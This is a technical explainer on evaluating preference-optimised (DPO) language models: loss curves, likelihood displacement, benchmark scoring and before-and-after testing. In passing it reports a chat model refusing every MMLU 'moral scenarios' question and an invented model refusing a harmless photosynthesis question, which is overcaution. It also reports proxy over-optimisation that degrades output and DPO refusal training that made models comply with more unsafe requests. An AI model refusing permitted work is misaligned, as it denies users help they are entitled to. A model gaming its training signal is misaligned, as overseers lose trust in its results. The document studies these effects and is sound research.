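# Evaluating preference-optimised language models with generation benchmarks and checks on generated text

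## What preference optimisation changes and what generation benchmarks measure

Preference optimisation trains a language model to favour the better-rated of two answers to the same prompt. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, then show it examples of requests with good answers so that it learns to answer. Preference optimisation follows, and shifts which of its possible answers the model tends to give. The model may become more helpful, more long-winded or worse at arithmetic, and evaluators can't tell which from the training run alone. They therefore give the model tasks and mark what it writes. A generation benchmark is a standard collection of these tasks, such as math problems, logic puzzles and requests with strict conditions on the form of the reply.

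### From example answers to preference pairs

The stage that uses examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as next-token training on prompts paired with desired answers, so that the model learns to imitate those answers. The model at the end of this stage is the SFT checkpoint. Preference optimisation usually starts from this checkpoint, so it is the natural baseline for a before-and-after comparison.

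Imitation shows a model only what to write. A preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, also shows it what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people pick the better one. Pairs can also be built without human judgments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs for its reasoning models in which every chosen answer came from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and every rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). The team used model size in place of a rating and did not compare the answers in each pair.

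### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on such pairs by minimising a loss. The loss is easiest to read in two steps. The first defines the gain $g$ of an answer $y$:

$$
g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

The second compares the gains of the two answers in a pair:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]
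$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The gain therefore measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the two gains. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift away from the reference model already brings the loss close to zero, so the gradient that would move the model further shrinks. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the scaled difference to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns that value into a penalty. The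 product $\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]$ is called the reward margin.

As an example with invented numbers, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the SFT checkpoint give the chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and the rejected answer −70. At the first step both gains are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Later in training, the model gives the chosen answer −78 and the rejected answer −75. The gains are now +2 and −5, the margin is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, and the loss is about 0.40. The loss has fallen even though the rejected answer is still more probable, because DPO only counts change relative to the reference model. Since only the difference between the gains matters, the loss can fall even when the chosen answer loses probability. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and the next section covers it.

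The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Suppose some reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good an answer is, and the aim is to maximise it minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible model for that aim has a known form:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)
$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Now assume, with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, that a rater picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the DPO loss. No separate reward model is necessary, and the limit on drift survives inside the formula, as *A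 Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, through the reference model.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The model generates no text during training, because every token in the loss comes from a fixed dataset. This matters for evaluation because a run can finish before anyone has seen any text the new model generates.

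Two related methods have the model write answers during training. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference pairs to train a separate reward model, a network that scores any answer. The language model then writes answers, and training pushes it towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to the SFT checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program might compare a final number with the known solution or run the model's code against test cases, and the model receives a reward for answers that pass.

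### Scoring given options and marking written text

A tester who has a question with four answer options can find out what the model "thinks" without letting it write. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level math questions, uses the standard procedure. For each option, the testing software adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the question and the tokens before:

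$$
\mathcal{L}(y\mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})
$$

where $\ell$ is the option's length in tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer, usually after an adjustment for length, because every extra token drags the sum down. A cheaper variant looks only at the first token of the reply and asks which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability there.

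*Look at the Text* (2024) notes that early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret their completions, which made it hard to test them on generated text. Models fresh from pre-training still have this problem, so *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests them on whether they rank a better answer above a worse one. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model can write a proper reply, so a tester can give it the question, let it write until it stops or reaches a length limit, and mark the text.

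The two procedures can disagree. In an invented example, a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) argon. After preference optimisation, the model has a 6% chance of opening its reply with the letter B, 2% with A, and 1% each with C and D. The other 90% goes to openings such as "Great question". The first-token test compares only the four letters, so it records a correct answer because B has the highest probability among them. It would record the same result for an SFT checkpoint that put 80% on B, so the test shows no difference between the two models.

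When the model has to write its answer, it may discuss the history of botany at length, mention all four gases and reach the length limit before choosing one. It may refuse, saying that it cannot advise on the handling of gases. Or it may write "B" but fail to produce the token that ends a reply, then invent a new question and answer it "D", which a poorly designed marking program will take as the final answer. All three replies score zero, and a user would find them useless.

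Preference data can push a model towards longer answers and more refusals. Ettinger and colleagues observe that chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that models often learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. Models can also learn to refuse from pairs in which the chosen answer declines a risky request.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first-token probabilities disagree with its written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer on 51.4% of questions. The model refused to write an answer to any question in the "moral scenarios" subject, where first-token scoring could still give it credit. Over the whole exam, though, first-token scoring gave it a lower score than its written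 answers did (34.9% against 41.0%). The rate of disagreement varied a lot between models, down to 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 10% for one small Mistral model. These models are old, so their rates are a poor guide to current ones. But because first-token scoring can err in either direction, no fixed correction will make it accurate.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide newer and much broader evidence in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They tested 95 models on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They rewrote each option as a plain statement, checked which statement the model assigned the highest probability, and compared this with the model's answer when prompted. Accuracy by statement probability rose slowly with model size and barely changed with instruction tuning. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size, and instruction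 tuning allowed it to exceed accuracy by statement probability at smaller model sizes. They interpret this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its tendencies into an answer. If so, a test that doesn't prompt the model for an answer will miss much of the effect of tuning.

However, in a control experiment, results from ordinary option scoring, with the question and all options in view, rose with model size much as those from prompting did. The main result is therefore strong evidence against ranking bare statements but only weak evidence against the usual multiple-choice procedure. It also compares pre-trained models with finished ones, so it does not isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

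*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) argues that scores from generated text are noisy and depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, and uses a probability-based check for that reason. This is a fair concern, although when Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of options on opinion questions, written answers were the more stable measure for five of six models. If people will use a model by reading its replies, an evaluation needs to test those replies despite the noise.

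### Why three kinds of task

Evaluations usually combine benchmarks for math, hard reasoning outside math, and instruction following, because preference optimisation can damage any one of these abilities without damaging the others.

A math problem takes many correct steps in a row, so one mistake can spoil the answer, which a program can check. Falling scores can reveal errors in derivations or solutions that never reach a result. Hard reasoning tasks, such as logic puzzles or graduate-level science questions, show whether a change extends beyond math. Training on preference pairs that contain a lot of math may well raise math scores but lower scores on other tasks.

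Instruction-following tests measure whether a model can control the form of its answer, such as by replying in under 100 words, using no commas, or answering in three sections. A model can get every fact right and still fail them. Ettinger and colleagues found longer answers useful for reasoning but undesirable in ordinary chat, so a change that lengthens a model's answers could raise its math score and also make it exceed a word limit. The panel therefore needs both kinds of test, and averaging their scores would hide this difference.

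The panel does not measure safety or whether anyone prefers the answers. Evaluators use win rates from a judge model to measure preference.

### One recipe, stage by stage

Older results gave little reason to expect large gains from DPO on such tests. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general chat pairs. Reasoning scores stayed close to their SFT levels, and DPO lowered the MMLU score from 60.92 to 59.88.

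The Olmo 3 report gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, much of which uses checkable answers. The table covers two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. IFEval and IFBench test whether models follow checkable instructions.

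| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
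| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

In the Think model, DPO raised AIME by 4.5 points and ZebraLogic by 4.0, but lowered both instruction-following scores. Someone who tested only math and puzzles would have reported an improvement and missed these declines. The MATH score of 95.6 left little room for improvement, so it doesn't indicate whether DPO helped.

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated, and IFEval was among the noisier benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Their report also gives a second pair of IFEval scores for the same two checkpoints, 83.7 and 82.3, which reduces the loss from 3.3 points to 1.4. But the 7-billion-parameter Think model's scores also fell, from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval and from 30.0 to 28.3 on IFBench, averaged over three runs. A small real loss seems most consistent with these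 figures. The GPQA gain of 1.9 points is harder to trust because that benchmark varies by about 1.5 points from run to run.

Only the change from SFT to DPO isolates the effect of the preference pairs. The final column would mislead readers about that effect, because the last stage trained directly on instructions that a program can check, including types of constraint from IFEval itself. The final IFEval score is 89.0, well above the SFT score, which hides the earlier dip.

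The pairs are the most obvious explanation for why DPO helped here when it did so little for the Mistral model. In a test on a development version of the 7-billion model, further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired the same chosen answers with the weak model's rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a commentary on the release, reports the developers' intuition that the model learns more from the gap between the two answers than from the quality of the chosen one. The experiment fits that idea, but this study and the Mistral one differ in so much else (base model, data, benchmarks) that comparing them proves little.

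All the DPO scores in the table might be better than a single untuned run would achieve, because the developers trained several candidates with different learning rates and dataset sizes and used these same benchmarks to pick among them. Readers can repeat the tests, since the institute has published the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, which are named in the model card *olmo 3.1 32b instruct*.

### The order of the work

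An evaluator starts by looking at the training curves and considering what they don't measure. They then run the same tests on both the SFT checkpoint and the preference-optimised model, and score the answers by the same rules. The tests cover math first, then other hard reasoning, following checkable instructions, and open-ended answers. Finally, the evaluator works out which differences exceed the noise and reads the generated text.

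## What the training loss and reward curves leave out

Training software for DPO usually plots the loss, the reward margin, the separate rewards of the chosen and rejected answers (β times each answer's gain over the reference model), and the share of pairs with a positive margin. All of these are computed on answers from the dataset rather than on text the model wrote, so good curves don't by themselves show that the model has improved.

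### One loss value, many possible models

In an invented example with β = 0.1, training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −100 to −130 and the rejected answer's from −110 to −190. The changes are −30 and −80, so the margin is 0.1 × (−30 + 80) = 5, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007. Training was meant to favour the chosen answer but has made it about ten trillion times less likely ($e^{30} \approx 10^{13}$), and plots of the loss and margin would still look like those of a very successful run.

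Adding the same number to both gains leaves the loss unchanged. Three runs from the same starting point (also invented) can therefore end with the same loss and margin:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −110 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −130 | −190 | −3 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Run B | −100 | −160 | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
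| Run C | −80 | −140 | +2 | 5 | 0.007 |

The chosen reward separates these runs, so it is worth plotting on its own. It shows that the chosen answer lost probability in run A, but not which answers gained it.

The factor of $10^{13}$ may also be less serious than it sounds. An answer with a log-probability of −100 has a probability below $10^{-43}$, so the model would practically never generate it word for word anyway. If the answer is 150 tokens long, a drop of 30 units averages 0.2 per token, which is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 0.82. The drop could come from a mild change of style spread over the whole answer, or from two or three tokens near the start that have become almost impossible while the rest are unchanged. The plotted value is the same in both cases because it is a sum over all tokens.

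Real runs show the same pattern. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected answers from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6. The model is small and old and went over the same few pairs many times, so the size of the fall is probably not typical.

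Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, plotted the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected). The loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one. A model can therefore reach a very low loss by learning only to avoid rejected answers.

### Where the lost probability can go

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they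 are much worse.

Their simplest experiments use single-token answers. Each prompt contains a statement and asks the model whether it agrees. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair, such as "Yes" preferred over "No". With that pair, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the tokens whose probability rose notably were other forms of the same word, such as lower-case "yes", so a reader would hardly notice the change.

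Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Gemma-2B, trained on the same pair, also shifted towards "yes" and "Yeah". The figures record the largest drop at any point in training, averaged over ten runs, so they may overstate the drop in a finished model. Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of drop, called likelihood displacement, to interactions among many training examples or many tokens. Those explanations are ruled out here because each model was trained on a single example with one-token responses.

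### Why similar pairs cause it

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its hidden state, an internal vector, with a vector stored for that token. A larger inner product makes the token more probable. When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, the DPO gradient moves the hidden state in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This raises or lowers every other token's inner product, depending on how well that token's vector aligns with the difference.

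An invented example with two coordinates, "negation" and "brevity", shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The direction of the update is "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Its inner product with "Yes" is +3, with "No" −1 and with "Never" −3. Suppose the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never". One step of length 1 along that direction (in units of the difference) leaves about 13% on "No", 86% on "Yes" and 0.1% on "Never". "No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely, so the loss has fallen, and the model now says yes. "Never" had more negation than "No", and moving away from it meant moving towards agreement. (In real training the token vectors change too, which this example ignores.)

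For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$
\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2
$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the measure, researchers ranked the pairs in a large preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The chosen answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as the group's score rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a reader may not be able to spot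 the similarity that matters.

Some pairs are plainly too similar, though. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example from UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." They also found that after training Llama 3-8B, the average log-probability on held-out test pairs fell for both chosen and rejected answers, so displacement also occurs on pairs the model has not seen during training.

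Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the push away from that answer. The chosen answers keep more probability, and the margin shrinks. They report that the resulting models did better than models trained with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and in win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If that result holds up, choosing the run with the larger margin would have meant choosing the worse model.

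### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an attempt to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. The researchers had the model write two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled whether each was a refusal. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Ties were common because both models already refused most of the time, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

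DPO made the models refuse less often even though it lowered the loss as it should, so someone with only the loss curve would have reported that safety training had worked. On the training prompts, the refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Pairs of two refusals are another instance of the "No" over "Never" case, and training moved probability from refusing to complying.

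When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates went up. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. This is convincing evidence that similarity caused the drop here. However, the setting favours the effect, because the models generated both answers in each pair and most pairs contained almost no information about whether to refuse.

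### How the curves change over a long run

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies of DPO. The rejected answer's probability drops very fast, training turns into mere suppression of rejected answers, and probability disperses to answers outside the dataset. They explain the first two by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_w$ (chosen) and $\pi_l$ (rejected):

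$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}
$$

If the chosen answer has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, a small change in the rejected probability affects the loss 100 times as much as an equal change in the chosen one. As the rejected probability $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the gradient for the chosen answer shrinks to zero and the gradient for the rejected one grows without limit.

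In the weight update, the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected answers have equal and opposite coefficients, with magnitude β times σ(−margin), which shrink as the margin grows. The update doesn't become very large just because the rejected answer has become improbable. Yan and colleagues also give a more plausible reason for the chosen answer becoming less probable, which is that the two answers share many tokens and patterns, so suppressing one partly suppresses the other.

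The researchers illustrate the whole sequence with a tiny network that has four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appear in the preference data. The chosen answers first gain probability, then lose it to the two unseen answers. The researchers acknowledge that showing the network the same pairs repeatedly exaggerates the effect. But *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images and text. Under standard DPO, the chosen reward rose at first and then declined markedly after step 1,000, so a healthy curve early in a run doesn't guarantee that it will stay healthy.

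*3D-Properties* also compared sources of answer pairs for Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model, using math problems. GPT-4 graded solutions from 1 to 5, and the 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO. After DPO, that share rose to 37.1% when both answers in each pair came from the model being trained (on-policy), and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere (off-policy). The probability of the rejected answers also fell most slowly in on-policy training.

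DPO raised the 33-billion-parameter model's score from 44.5% to 47.5% with on-policy pairs and to 46.6% with off-policy pairs. The Olmo 3 Think model also improved on AIME with pairs written entirely by other models. Off-policy pairs may be riskier, but an evaluator can't tell from the source of the pairs whether a run damaged the model.

### When displacement does no harm

DPO has improved instruction following and benchmark scores in many published models, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in such settings and need no remedy. They also say it's hard to characterise, in general, which answers gain probability.

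There is even an argument that the chosen answers ought to lose probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, start from the common case in which supervised fine-tuning used the chosen answers, so that the reference model's own output resembles them. The average gain of the chosen answers is then roughly an average over answers that the reference model would write:

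$$
\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(y_w)\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\bigr)
$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The average gain in log probability is approximately the negative of this divergence, so it is zero if the model hasn't changed and negative if it has, whether the model got better or worse. In the experiments, win rates rose as the average gain first dropped below zero, then fell as it dropped further. The approximation is less accurate when the chosen answers come from another model and the SFT checkpoint never trained on them.

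These results are from 2024 and from fairly small models. Later work has mostly confirmed that displacement is common, but the evidence that it does harm is much narrower. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats displacement as a general tendency of DPO and cites eleven papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the lost probability can also move to outputs in which the model already had high confidence, which it calls squeezing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods, but its example of harm is still the Gemma refusal experiment from 2024.

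Later work has also qualified the advice to discard the pairs that cause displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead. On Llama-3-8B, this gave better alignment scores than several methods designed to prevent displacement.

A rising chosen reward doesn't show much either, because developers can produce one by adding a supervised term with weight α to the loss. Cho and colleagues show that the push on the chosen answer then has strength β·σ(−margin) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is at least ten times as strong as the preference part, so the curve rises largely because the model is getting more supervised fine-tuning.

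### Two kinds of accuracy on preference pairs

The plotted "accuracy" in a DPO run is usually reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has gained more log-probability during training than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined ranking accuracy instead in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. This is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A pair can count as correct on the first measure and wrong on the second if the rejected answer was sufficiently more probable before training.

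If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the preferred one by $c$, the new model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.31 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. Few runs reach the lower threshold on difficult pairs.

In practice, preference training barely changed how models ranked pairs of responses. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initial ranking errors by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum. Finished chat models of that period had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one of them, or 54% after an adjustment for length. The researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and these results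 support their position, since people found such models useful even though they ranked pairs little better than chance.

The more important finding for an evaluator is that ranking accuracy kept rising after the model's written answers began to lose more often to a baseline's. The team saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during a single pass over the data and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 500 prompts with the baseline's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but the win rate fell as the weights moved further from the starting point. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that stage, so checking for a rising held-out loss, the usual sign of overfitting, would not have revealed the problem. This result comes from one small model on one dataset, judged by GPT-4 on prompts from the training data.

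### Too much of a good thing

The pattern has a precedent in reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained a proxy reward model to imitate it, and then optimised against the proxy. Optimising too far against an imperfect proxy can lower the gold score, an effect known as over-optimisation.

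Further DPO training can make a model's output worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. Where β allowed a lot of movement, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once.

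They fitted the win rate with the curve from the 2022 work, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$
R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)
$$

The fitted curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. Its error was half that of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ fit about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than they support this particular formula.

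Neither the training loss nor reward accuracy had much relation to the win rate, so neither gave useful warning of its decline. For IPO, a related loss, there was a weak link between reward accuracy and win rate, but only because bigger models both fit the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. The link disappeared among models of the same size. The win rate still rose and then fell after correcting for answer length, so growing wordiness doesn't fully explain the decline.

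### Margins across different values of β

Developers often run DPO with several values of β and keep the best model. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) examined what happens when they choose the one with the largest preference margin. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 and scored each result on short probes of logic, arithmetic, format and other abilities. For LLaMA-2-7B, runs with larger margins tended to score lower on logic, with a correlation of −0.91.

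That number is striking but easy to overinterpret. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding correlation was +0.27. The logic score averages three probes, which can disagree widely. In one Mistral run, the average of +0.04 came from scores of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. Each run lasted 200 steps, trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), and started from a pre-trained model with no supervised fine-tuning. Pollanen also interprets a larger β as more pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in the derivation of DPO a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

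Margins aren't directly comparable between runs with different β, because the margin is the gap between the two gains multiplied by β. A gap of 50 gives a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007 when β is 0.1, but a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474 when β is 0.01. A table that ranks such runs by loss or margin therefore partly ranks them by β.

The probes are also scored by log-probability rather than from written answers. In the Mistral runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was highest at β = 0.02. Pollanen interprets this as the benchmark hiding damage to reasoning and describes the logic scores there as strongly negative, but his table gives −0.02 for that run, among the better values in the sweep. The result could equally mean that three log-probability probes are a poor guide to what the model can work out in writing. The sweep does show that a large margin can coexist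 with weak results elsewhere, as it clearly does for LLaMA-2-7B, but it doesn't establish that large margins generally go with bad reasoning.

### What the curves are good for

Training curves are mainly useful for catching runs that have failed outright. The loss must start at 0.693, whatever the data and β. A different value suggests that the software has loaded the wrong reference model or that the two copies of the model process the text differently. If the loss stays at 0.693, the learning rate may be far too low, the weights may be frozen, or a bug may have put the same text in both halves of each pair. Large spikes or NaN values suggest that the learning rate is too high. A loss that collapses within a few dozen steps can mean the same, or that a trivial feature, such as a stray formatting mark, reveals which answer is preferred.

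If the code swaps the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, the model learns to prefer the worse answers, but the loss still falls smoothly and the reward curves look normal. Results on held-out pairs look normal too if those pairs pass through the same code. Reading a few pairs as the training program receives them will catch the bug.

Small fluctuations in the curves deserve little attention. Yan and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same data and found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated a lot, while the reward model's was much steadier, so a single reading of DPO's accuracy is unreliable. Pollanen suggests one use for the fluctuations. In his Mistral runs, the average step-to-step change in the margin dropped by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009, close to where the logic scores were least stable. He proposes using such jumps as a sign of where to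 test more closely, since they take little compute to find, but the evidence so far comes from one sweep.

When the chosen reward falls steeply or the held-out loss starts to rise, it is worth generating some text to check, because neither change is enough to judge the model by. Win rates in the 2024 experiments often peaked well before the end of the data, so it also makes sense to save several checkpoints during a run and test each one, rather than keep only the last or the one with the lowest loss.

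## Running the same test on both models and marking the answers

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of preference optimisation only if the weights are the only thing that changes between the two runs. Many other things can change, usually because the testing software applies different defaults to the SFT checkpoint and the tuned model. Such a mistake can easily change a score by more than the training did.

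### The text around the question

Both models need the same chat template, the fixed layout of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Preference optimisation normally keeps the SFT checkpoint's template, but the template is in a file beside the weights, and a training script can save an altered copy or no copy at all. The testing software may then send one of the models a question without these markers. That model tends to continue the question instead of answering it, or to answer and then write a made-up user turn. Its scores drop on every benchmark at once, including those unrelated to the preference data.

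The quickest check is to print the full prompt for one question from each run, including the markers, and compare the two character by character. The template also has to match the one used in training. In *Router Prior Bias*, for example, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) formatted their training data with each target model's own template.

A system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) can change how long, cautious or chatty the answers are. Preference optimisation changes the same things, so an evaluator may mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the training. Leaving the system prompt empty doesn't reliably prevent this, because some chat templates insert a default one.

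These choices differ between standard software libraries, so two scores reported for the same benchmark may come from rather different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared four open-source libraries in a newsletter post. All four use the same GPQA science questions, but each words the instructions differently. One always adds the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", another adds it only for some models, and two add none. Their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

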